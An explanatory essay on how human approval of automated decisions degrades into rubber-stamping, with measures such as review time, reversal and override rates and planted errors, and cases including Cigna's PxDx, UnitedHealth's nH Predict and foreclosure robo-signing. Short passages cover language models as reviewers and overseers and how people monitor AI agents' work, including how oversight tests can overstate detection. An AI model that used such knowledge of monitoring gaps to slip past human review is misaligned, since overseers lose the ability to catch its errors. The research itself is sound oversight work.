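# How human approval of automated decisions turns into rubber-stamping: review speed, incentives and remedies

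## What a human sign-off is for and how to tell whether it works

A human sign-off is the approval a person must give before an automated or prepared output takes effect. Insurers, courts and welfare offices rely on it where software or junior staff draft decisions. Rubber-stamping means approving without examining the case well enough to notice an error. A careful approval and a rubber stamp are hard to tell apart in the file because both leave the same name and date.

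Suppose a city's housing benefit office installs software that reads applications and drafts refusals. An official receives fifty drafts a day and approves each one on a screen. One applicant's employer pays her every four weeks, but the software mistakes the amount for a weekly wage and drafts a refusal because her income is too high. The official could find the mistake within five minutes by opening the payslip in her file, but not by reading only the draft, which is internally consistent.

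Cities and companies keep such officials for many reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine, including slowing a process down and saving jobs. The applicant needs someone to correct the error and answer for the decision. She also needs a reason she can contest, which in her case is a stated income she can check against her payslip. All of this depends on the official reading the file. An official who has not read it can only repeat the software's reason, and can take responsibility only in the sense of taking the blame. Crootof and colleagues note that organisations sometimes want a person in the process as the "fall guy".

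How many errors human reviewers correct has to be measured. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, for a time with no human involvement. An audit that Crootof and colleagues cite found that 93% of these fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers may have helped a good deal, although the two groups of cases may also have differed. Even so, the review was a poor check because it let through so many false accusations.

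Effective oversight is therefore defined by its results. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective only when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, similarly define it as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using the system. By that standard, requiring a sign-off can be worse than not requiring one. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from the research available at the time that people mostly cannot provide the protection policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight creates a false sense of security that makes faulty systems easier to adopt.

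### Nominal and effective authority

The housing official has nominal authority, the formal right to approve or refuse. Effective authority is actual influence over the outcome, which depends on knowing the case. Aghion and Tirole (1997) drew the same distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In their model, a superior with too many decisions to make endorses poor proposals because she has no time to learn about them.

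An overseer needs authority as well as knowledge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring, which requires an overseer to understand what the system is doing, from intervention, which requires the means to stop or change it. An official may spot the payslip but still have little effective authority if their manager counts every rejection against a daily target.

The target matters because it limits the time the official can spend on each draft. Reviewer throughput is the number of decisions one reviewer approves or rejects in a given time, here fifty a day. Handle time is the time an organisation expects or records for one case, here six minutes if the official spends five hours a day on drafts. The minimum reading time is the shortest time in which a competent reviewer could find a typical error in a case, here about five minutes, so a handle time of six minutes leaves enough time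 to read each draft. If the office doubles the daily load to a hundred drafts, handle time falls to three minutes, and even the most conscientious official cannot read them all. Batch approval, one action that approves many cases at once, brings the time per case close to zero.

Reviewers who have enough time may still not read what they approve, and a manager who measures only review time will miss both automation bias and approval fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval requests.

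### Time per case

Review time is usually the easiest measure to obtain, because the software that presents the cases can log it. An average below the minimum reading time proves that some files went unread, and the share the reviewer can have read is at most the average divided by the minimum. If reviewers average two minutes on files that take five to read, they can have read at most 40% of them. ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. If a case took only a minute to read, they could have read at most one in fifty.

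An average review time can't show whether every draft was properly reviewed. An average of six minutes over fifty drafts could mean that an official spent six minutes on each. It could equally mean that the official spent fifteen minutes on each of twenty drafts and clicked through the other thirty. *Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a similar mixture in recruitment. A hiring manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with one click because of a low automated score. Finding out how rejected candidates were reviewed requires the times for rejections alone, and preferably their full distribution.

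Time spent on a review is also not the same as scrutiny. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief with two wrong figures. One checks it against the source documents, corrects both figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst looks better when judged by speed, but passes both errors on to whoever uses the brief.

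A record of what the reviewer opened would be more informative. In an experiment with a language model as the reviewer, Lijo logged every lookup in the source filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, 29 of 40 reviews contained no lookup, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. No wrong figures got through when the instructions gave the true rate. Across all conditions, the reviewer corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error, and all 16 missed errors came from reviews where it hadn't looked up such a line. The result isn't direct evidence about people, but it suggests that an office should log whether anyone opened the payslip.

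### Reversals on appeal

The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that are overturned. Unlike review time and override rates, it includes a judgement from outside the original review. In *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the American health policy research organisation KFF examined requests for an insurer's permission before treatment, whether or not software prepared the answer. It found that in 2025 large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the public scheme for older and disabled Americans. The rate was 47% in managed plans for people on low incomes and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace.

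According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials that year and won, at least in part, 80.7% of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all denials, in full or in part. Nobody re-examined the 88.5% that were not appealed. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9%, if all of those were sound, to 98%, if none were. The appeal figures alone cannot narrow that range, so they do not show that two thirds of the denials were wrong.

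Even the 9% is an uncertain measure of bad reviews. KFF points out that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked a document, in which case the reviewer could have read it properly and refused. A low number of appeals doesn't show that reviews are sound either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) observes that people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences. American insurers need not publish how many appeals they received, so a reported reversal rate of zero can mean that every appeal failed or that there were none. Appeals also don't reveal wrongful grants, because a housing applicant has no reason to challenge an approval.

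### Override rates and known errors

The override rate, the share of machine outputs that reviewers reject or change, doesn't by itself show whether reviewers are judging independently. A rate of 1% could mean that the machine is excellent or that reviewers never read its outputs.

Suppose two branches of the housing office each handle 1,000 drafts a month. In the north branch, the software is wrong in 10 drafts, and the official reads everything and rejects those 10. In the south branch, the software is wrong in 100 drafts, and the official reads nothing and rejects 10 at random to look attentive. On average, one of those 10 contains a real error. Management then adds 50 drafts with known mistakes to each branch's work. The north official might catch 47 of them. The south official, who still rejects 1% of drafts at random, has about a 90% chance of catching one or none.

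| | North branch | South branch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drafts with an error | 10 | 100 |
| Drafts the official rejects | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Real errors among the rejected drafts | 10 | about 1 |
| Wrong refusals sent to applicants | 0 | about 99 |
| Planted errors caught, of 50 | 47 | 0 or 1 |

The override rate fails here because it combines different events. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) distinguishes four: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an ambiguous case to someone else. All ten of the north official's rejections are corrections. Nine of the south official's ten are needless changes, and the rate does not show the 99 accepted errors.

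In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate how often a person follows the machine from how well the person chooses when to follow it. They calculate the loss from each by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the machine equally often. If we apply this loosely to the south branch, overruling the machine in ten perfectly chosen cases would still leave 90 wrong refusals. Choosing the ten at random would leave 99, plus nine wrongful grants. So most of the harm comes from overruling the machine too rarely, and the rest from overruling it in the wrong cases.

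*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures reliance only in cases where the person's own judgement differs from the machine's, because when the two agree, nobody can infer whether the person relied on the machine. Most offices never record what the official thought before seeing the draft, so they can't tell whether an official who agreed with the machine was relying on it.

Comparing the official's override rate with the machine's error rate helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and test software, proposes this indicator and holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". That is right over a long run of cases, though a short run may contain no errors to find. In the south branch, the gap between a 1% override rate and a 10% error rate would show that the official was missing errors. But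 an official who rejected 100 drafts at random would match the error rate exactly and catch about 10 of the 100 errors. Somebody must also measure the error rate first, which again means establishing which drafts are wrong.

An organisation can obtain known errors by planting them in advance, as above, or by having an independent examiner re-check decisions that the reviewer has already approved. In the south branch about a tenth of the approved refusals are wrong, so re-checking 30 of them would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error. Showing that the north branch's error rate is low takes more checks. By a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies to AI drafts, an examiner needs 300 checks without an error to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

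The test must also include drafts known to be correct, because an official who rejects everything catches every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied language models as overseers. When the overseers received a detailed account of how the work had proceeded, their miss rate fell from 1.4% to zero, but their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Among 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that is 7 more errors caught and 105 more sound items rejected.

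Planted errors have weaknesses too, and airports have run into several. Threat image projection superimposes X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs on images of real luggage and records how many each screener catches. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. They then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the composite images. After adjustment for how the images were sampled, 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for weapons projected onto bags and 65% for those projected onto loose items in a tray. The 88% hit rate may therefore partly reflect screeners' skill at recognising fake images.

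Planting many errors can also make reviewers more alert than usual. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of the field, reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. The 50 planted drafts raise the share of errors in the north branch from 1% to nearly 6%, so the official may well be more alert during the test than in an ordinary month. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, add that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test and that such tests plausibly overstate real detection. Because these distortions mostly make reviewers look better than they are, a low catch rate on realistic planted errors is stronger evidence than a high one.

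The question now extends to organisations where AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, prepare decisions and people approve them. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a principal reason such oversight fails is that agents produce work faster than people can review it. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to disclose what share of deliberately flawed agent proposals their staff override. They found no published test of this kind on the people who review agents' work at these companies.

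### Records, experiments, models and rulings

Most of what is known about rubber-stamping in real institutions comes from court filings, leaked spreadsheets and official statistics. These records cover reviewers working under their actual workloads. They usually include times and volumes, sometimes reversals, and seldom the correct answer to each case, so it is far easier to prove from them that files went unread than that somebody read them.

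In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong and can change one condition at a time, so they can measure catch rates and say what caused them. But the setting is artificial, since volunteers usually have no supervisor, no backlog and no applicant on the telephone. Formal models are even further removed from real work. They can be used to derive, from stated assumptions, the workload or reward at which a reviewer would stop reading, but they cannot show how often real reviewers reach that point.

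Laws and court rulings determine what an institution must prove, and their wording of "meaningful human involvement" varies by jurisdiction. A rule can require documents or performance. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe this as a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests of the people who oversee a system, which take a lot of time and money. The south branch would pass most checklists because it has a trained official, a reject button and an override rate above zero.

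## Insurance denials signed by doctors in seconds

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they judge medically unnecessary. Many states require a doctor to review such refusals, so insurers employ doctors, known as medical directors, to do it. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that medical directors at Cigna had used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to refuse over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputes much of this account, and a lawsuit over PxDx is still under way.

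### How PxDx works

A claim reaches Cigna after the patient has had the test, with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of about 50 tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it considers each one necessary. The list has more than 200 diagnosis codes for a vitamin D test. Software compares the codes on the claim with the list, and if they match, Cigna pays automatically.

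If they don't match, the claim goes into a queue for a medical director. Cigna says a doctor receives no more than 50 claims at a time, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* in the trade publication Becker's. Former employees say the doctor then denies the whole batch with one electronic signature. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Each patient receives a letter with the doctor's name on it.

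Cigna and its former staff disagree about what the doctor looks at before signing. In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna's lawyers say the doctor looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team designed PxDx, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. Cigna told the reporters it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna's denial may be true if examining a claim means looking at its codes, but the lawyers' list does not include the patient's medical record.

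Without the patient's medical record, a doctor has little chance of catching a wrong refusal. The software has already compared the codes with the policy, so a doctor who repeats the comparison can find only software errors. The codes may not show why a patient needs the test.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain in 2021. His own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Only someone who knew about his symptoms could have avoided the first refusal. The failed appeal shows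 that a doctor can cite the records and still get the answer wrong.

### The arithmetic of 1.2 seconds

ProPublica reported an average of 1.2 seconds per refusal. At that rate, the 300,000 refusals took 100 hours in total. At one minute each, they would have taken 5,000 hours.

The article attributes the 1.2-second average to company documents but does not explain how it was calculated. The figure may come from a standard of one minute per batch. Cigna's internal spreadsheets gave each type of task a standard handle time, and one minute divided by 50, the largest batch that Cigna says it sends to a doctor, is exactly 1.2 seconds. If this guess is right, the figure describes how long Cigna expected doctors to take rather than how long they took. In the joint report, Cigna's lawyers call the figure inaccurate but do not offer another.

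The number of refusals per doctor leads to a similar conclusion without relying on that average. ProPublica reported, from an internal spreadsheet, that the doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Two others refused more than 80,000 and more than 63,000. Two months contain about 320 working hours, so the three doctors could have spent an average of at most about 10, 14 and 18 seconds per claim, respectively.

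| Refusals in two months | Refusals per working day | Hours needed at 1.2 seconds each | Most time possible per claim, with no other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121,000 | about 3,000 | 40 | 9.5 seconds |
| 80,000 | 2,000 | 27 | 14 seconds |
| 63,000 | about 1,600 | 21 | 18 seconds |

Cigna later said that the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate, but did not identify any mistake. The error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Even if the highest count were ten times too high, that doctor would have had only about a minute and a half per claim, assuming no time spent on other work.

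If a batch contains 50 claims for the same vitamin D test with the same diagnosis code, a doctor can check them all against the policy by reading it once, and a minute for the batch may be reasonable. But the doctor has then reviewed a rule and learned nothing about the 50 patients. One of the main questions in the lawsuit is whether that counts as a doctor's decision about each patient.

Reviewing each claim individually would have required far more staff. Cigna's spreadsheets gave four minutes as the time for a request for advance approval. At that rate, 300,000 claims would take 20,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 62 doctors. Cigna shared the spreadsheet with just over 70. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and would be an "administrative hassle".

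It would also have removed much of the reason for refusing these claims. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. The tests on the list typically cost about as much, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it later did. It estimated in an internal presentation that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and would save roughly $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, less than the reported cost of processing an ordinary one, so by these estimates the refusals would save money only if nobody spent much time on them.

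### Cigna's defence

In an undated rebuttal on its website, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that speeds up payments to doctors. It says the software pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that refusals through PxDx make up less than 1% of all the claims Cigna receives. It also says patients don't lose treatment, because the review happens afterwards. A doctor who entered the wrong diagnosis code can resubmit the claim with a new code and be paid automatically, or appeal. In a July 2023 press release, Cigna (2023) also said that most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal, since a provider in its network should not bill them for the test.

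These are good reasons to think each refusal does limited harm. A refused claim for a vitamin D test is much less serious than a refused operation. But they don't show that the doctors' review worked. If the 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims checked, the software paid about 4.7 million others in the same period. No doctor handled those, so the high payment rate isn't evidence of how carefully doctors handled the rest.

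The nerve test also casts doubt on the argument that PxDx speeds up payment. Before Cigna added the test to the list, it paid every claim for it without looking at the file. PxDx could hardly have made those payments much faster, and it was expected to stop thousands of them. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, told ProPublica that the company had been paying these claims and then stopped. In the joint report, Cigna's lawyers now say that PxDx both speeds up approvals and identifies claims that Cigna has a right to refuse.

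Cigna's rebuttal argues that the public Medicare scheme does much the same, refusing claims that lack an appropriate diagnosis code and offering no conversation with a doctor afterwards, whereas Cigna's doctors review every mismatch. ProPublica reports that the public schemes automatically reject wrongly coded claims but do not refuse payment on medical grounds. The difference matters because Cigna told van Terheyden that his test was medically unnecessary. If it had told him only that a code was wrong, the decision would have been clerical, and the case for requiring a doctor would have been weaker.

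The two sides also disagree about who gains. Cigna says that savings go to the employers and others who pay for the plans, that it does not profit from refusals, and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse. Muney was certain that PxDx had improved Cigna's finances and "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars". He thought this was good because everyone benefits when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care.

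### Whether appeals correct the refusals

The right of appeal is central to Cigna's defence, since appeals could in principle correct what a quick review missed. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal, according to an internal document that ProPublica obtained. At that rate, the 300,000 refusals would lead to 15,000 appeals, leaving 285,000 unappealed.

Low appeal rates are common. Insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, or roughly 98,000, according to federal data cited by Rogin in a report for PBS News Hour. People seem to appeal more often when an insurer refuses permission for treatment they have not yet had. ProPublica reported that in 2023 the chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, who was asking Cigna for documents about PxDx, noted that members of its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about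 one in five such refusals and that about 80% of those were overturned.

Nobody has published the reversal rate for PxDx appeals. If it were also 80%, the 15,000 appeals would lead to 12,000 reversals, or 4% of all refusals. The true rate could be much lower, because PxDx deals with simpler tests.

A clinic can also reverse a refusal without an appeal by correcting the diagnosis code and resubmitting the claim. If this happens often, the 5% figure understates how many mistakes get fixed, but Cigna's rebuttal does not give the number of resubmissions. These corrections come from the clinic's staff and Cigna's software, so they are not evidence that the medical director's signature did any good.

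Patients may rarely appeal because most owe nothing after a refusal, as Cigna says, and the clinic absorbs the loss. Howrigon and other former employees said that many patients who do receive a bill for a few hundred dollars would rather pay it than fight. Howrigon thought an insurer might reasonably ask, "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" He was describing the economics and did not claim that Cigna had adopted this as a policy. When 95% of refusals go unchallenged, a wrong one usually costs the insurer nothing, so a right of appeal gives it little incentive to review carefully.

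### Debby Day and the four-minute case

PxDx handled cheap tests after they had been done. Cigna's medical directors also decide on requests for expensive drugs, operations and hospital stays, often before the patient receives them. Nurses prepare these cases and can approve requests themselves, but they pass a request to a doctor if they recommend refusing it or are unsure. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes this work through the experience of Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna from 2005 until 2022.

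Day read the medical records and looked up guidelines and studies before she decided. She found serious mistakes in the nurses' files. One nurse recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck, although the injury was to the patient's hip and the scan was needed. Another had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn baby's, which Day believed would have led to a refusal of the baby's epilepsy assessment. In a third case, Cigna had refused a test as unnecessary for a patient with a sexually transmitted disease, but Day found that the patient had toenail fungus.

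Cigna measured how many cases Day finished. Every month it sent its medical directors a spreadsheet so that they could compare their totals. One of Day's managers called it the "productivity dashboard". In early 2022 the spreadsheet gave a handle time of four minutes for a request for advance approval, two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took, but Day and others said they were the maximum a doctor was supposed to spend.

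The spreadsheet also contained a score for each doctor. Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, so the reporters worked out a formula:

score = (number of cases × handle time for that type of case) ÷ time worked

They added up the cases of all types before dividing. The formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others. Cigna said the formula might be inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it.

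A doctor who works eight hours, or 480 minutes, on requests with a handle time of four minutes scores 100% if she completes 120 of them. If she takes ten minutes over each, she completes 48 and scores 40%. In October 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median for medical directors. To reach that score, the doctor in this example would have to complete 84 requests a day, spending an average of at most five minutes and 43 seconds on each, or less if she has meetings. She gets no extra credit for catching a nurse's mistake, even though doing so usually takes longer.

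Cigna warned Day that it could fire her if she did not complete the plan. She complained to her supervisor and to human resources that nobody was measuring the quality of decisions. She and others had asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell them. In a recorded call, the supervisor said no one was asking Day not to do quality work, but "we need to get your productivity up". Day refused to change how she worked. She took several months of part-time leave in 2021 because of the stress and retired in the spring of 2022.

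Day also said colleagues kept up by copying the nurse's wording for a refusal and moving on, a practice known inside the company as "click and close". Another former medical director described the practice and used the same name. Cigna said it had never heard the term, would not tolerate such behaviour and does not allow its doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation. It called Day a "disgruntled former employee".

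Cigna also objected that pressure to work fast cannot encourage refusals, because approving everything would be quicker. It said a refusal requires a closer look at the clinical data, a letter and perhaps a telephone call to the patient's doctor. Day and the other former director said refusing was quicker, because the nurse had already written the text of the refusal. Their account seems more plausible for this queue. The nurses had already approved the easy requests, so many of the remaining cases arrived with a recommendation to refuse. A doctor could accept the recommendation just by pasting the text, but had to find out what was wrong with it to reject it responsibly, and people under time pressure tend to accept whatever draft they receive.

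In a 2019 email, Day's supervisor wrote that transaction volume was one of the factors in deciding raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna told the reporters it was "false" that it tied doctors' pay to refusals or to their handle times. Both statements could be true, because a company can reward the number of completed cases without specifically rewarding refusals. But a doctor with a fixed working day can complete more cases only by spending less time on each. Cigna said it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, though managers might use it to discuss an unusually slow doctor's results, and that it was reassessing how it used the spreadsheet.

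Day's account is that of one employee in conflict with her employer, but it has good support from emails, the recorded call, the spreadsheets and two other former medical directors who agreed that Cigna valued speed. The evidence of pressure to work fast is therefore strong. There is less evidence about its consequences, because nobody has published error rates for the fast and slow doctors. In January 2022 a third of Day's colleagues had lower scores than she did, so a fair number of Cigna's doctors may have been taking their time.

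### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A company can also limit how far its staff depart from an algorithm's answer. A subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to forecast how long older patients would need care in a rehabilitation facility or nursing home after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast, which is less than five hours for a forecast of 20 days. UnitedHealth replied that the forecast was a guide and that doctors made the coverage decisions.

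A target of this kind undermines human judgement more directly than a time limit. A reviewer limited to four minutes can still correct an error they spot quickly, but under a 1% target the correction counts against them. Close agreement between staff and the algorithm is then no longer evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because management had asked for agreement.

UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, according to figures published in October 2024 by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The increase is consistent with pressure to follow an algorithm, but it doesn't establish the cause, because insurers were also changing their rules as the pandemic eased.

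In Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, patients and their families allege that the company substituted the nH Predict algorithm for doctors' judgement. In February 2025 the federal district court in Minnesota allowed their claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, and dismissed the rest. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether the company had kept that promise without deciding whether any patient should have received more care. The court has not found that the allegations are true.

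### The lawsuits over PxDx

The main case against Cigna rests on a similar promise. Suzanne Kisting-Leung and others sued in California in July 2023, and by 2024 the case had six named plaintiffs. They say their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and that Cigna let software decide instead. They want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx.

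In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's argument that it had kept that promise because doctors used PxDx to refuse the claims. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Dale Drozd held that the plan's plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Under that ruling, a bare click would break the promise, at least for now. The court has not decided whether Cigna's doctors did no more than click, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

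The judge used the reported review time in the same way. A California statute allows only licensed clinicians to refuse requests on medical grounds. He reasoned that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request, as the plaintiffs alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm. This part of the argument will weaken if Cigna proves that the average is wrong.

The judge considered evidence on one factual question and found no genuine dispute that the claims of Kisting-Leung and two other plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx. Cigna had submitted a statement from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three plaintiffs. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely conceals its use of PxDx, but they produced no evidence of this. Cigna (2024) said in its motion to dismiss that its records showed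 other reasons for the refusals. It had refused Kisting-Leung's two ultrasounds because her plan did not cover them, and it had closed the second plaintiff's claim because it never received her medical records. The third plaintiff had received fertility treatment, and the reason she herself reported was a missing or invalid procedure code.

The evidence before the court therefore indicated that three of the six people who sued over PxDx had never been subject to it. This shows how hard it is for patients to find out how an insurer reviewed their claims, though it doesn't weaken the case of the other three.

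The order also narrowed the case. The judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because none had identified a plan term that entitled them to the treatment in question. He allowed them to amend the complaint, but they chose not to. The two remaining claims, one for breach of Cigna's duty to act in members' interests and one under California's unfair competition law, are about how Cigna makes its decisions. The plaintiffs could now win by proving that no doctor really decided, even if every refusal was correct, so a victory would not show how many refusals were wrong.

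In its May 2025 answer to the complaint, which followed the order, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The label makes little difference to the dispute, because a fixed list can replace a doctor's judgement as completely as a sophisticated model can.

One of the three remaining plaintiffs, Abdulhussein Abbas, left the case in August 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order of Dismissal* (2026), dated 13 August, covers only him. The agreement behind it, the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), states that the dismissal does not affect the claims of the other two plaintiffs or the proposed class. Samantha Dababneh, whose vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, and Randall Rentsch, who had injections for a pinched nerve, remain plaintiffs. Only Dababneh still has a claim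 under the California law, because Rentsch brought his too late.

The next major question is whether the two plaintiffs can represent everyone else. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the court on 24 August to make the plaintiffs' brief on this question due on 29 October 2026, with Cigna's reply to follow in January 2027. It is unclear whether the plaintiffs filed the brief on time. Georgetown Law's list of major filings ends with the dismissal of 13 August. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

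Evidence from the case may eventually settle some of the disputed facts. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun to question its staff under oath. They share this work with the lawyers in Snyder v. The Cigna Group, a proposed class action in Connecticut that makes similar allegations about PxDx, and Cigna's witnesses testify only once for both cases. The most useful evidence would be logs of what each doctor opened before signing and how long each batch stayed on the screen, which would give a court a record of what the doctors did in place of the 1.2-second average.

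## Review times in foreclosures, search warrants, immigration appeals and air strikes

At Cigna, software chose which claims to refuse, and doctors quickly signed the refusals. American mortgage staff, judges and immigration officials have also approved papers within minutes or seconds, but other people had prepared those papers. Their records therefore help to separate the effects of workload and incentives from those of automation. In Israel's air strikes on Gaza, software reportedly picked the targets and officers approved them in about 20 seconds.

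### Foreclosure affidavits

In 23 American states and other jurisdictions, a lender had to go to court to take a home from a borrower who had stopped paying. An employee usually signed an affidavit, a sworn statement that the lender held the mortgage and that the borrower was behind on payments. If nobody disputed the facts, the judge could rule from the documents without a trial, so the court relied on the employee to have checked the facts.

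Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. He described the routine under oath in the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010). Outside lawyers drafted each affidavit and filled in the figures. His staff printed it, stamped his name on it and brought it to his cubicle without verifying the contents. He received about 400 documents a day, including deeds and mortgage transfers, and signed 6,000 to 8,000 a month.

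In late 2009 he may have signed 10,000 documents a month. ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered Robo Signer* puts that at 1.5 minutes per document, but that would have taken 250 hours a month. In an ordinary month of about 170 working hours, he had about one minute per document, even if he did nothing else.

Stephan testified that he compared each affidavit with the company's computer records. The Maine court found that he did some limited checking of figures but otherwise signed the affidavits without reading them and without a notary present, according to an order quoted in the blog Musings of a Passing Stranger (2010). The two accounts are partly consistent, because a person can look up a balance in a minute without reading the rest of the affidavit. But Stephan also swore that he had the mortgage records in his custody and that a true copy of the loan note was attached. He did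 not know how GMAC ensured its payment data were accurate, so his check could show only that the lawyers' figure matched the database. The court withdrew its earlier ruling against the homeowner, Nicole Bradbury.

Other companies worked in the same way. The inspector general of the US housing department, HUD, examined the five largest firms that collected payments on government-insured mortgages. The resulting report, *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), found that employees at all five routinely swore to facts they had not checked. According to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase admitted that she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

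The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) gives the fullest account of the signers' working conditions. Some signers admitted to signing up to 600 documents a day, which allows 48 seconds each in an eight-hour day. Most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. The bank had given them the title "vice president of loan documentation", which carried no duties except signing. One of them had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

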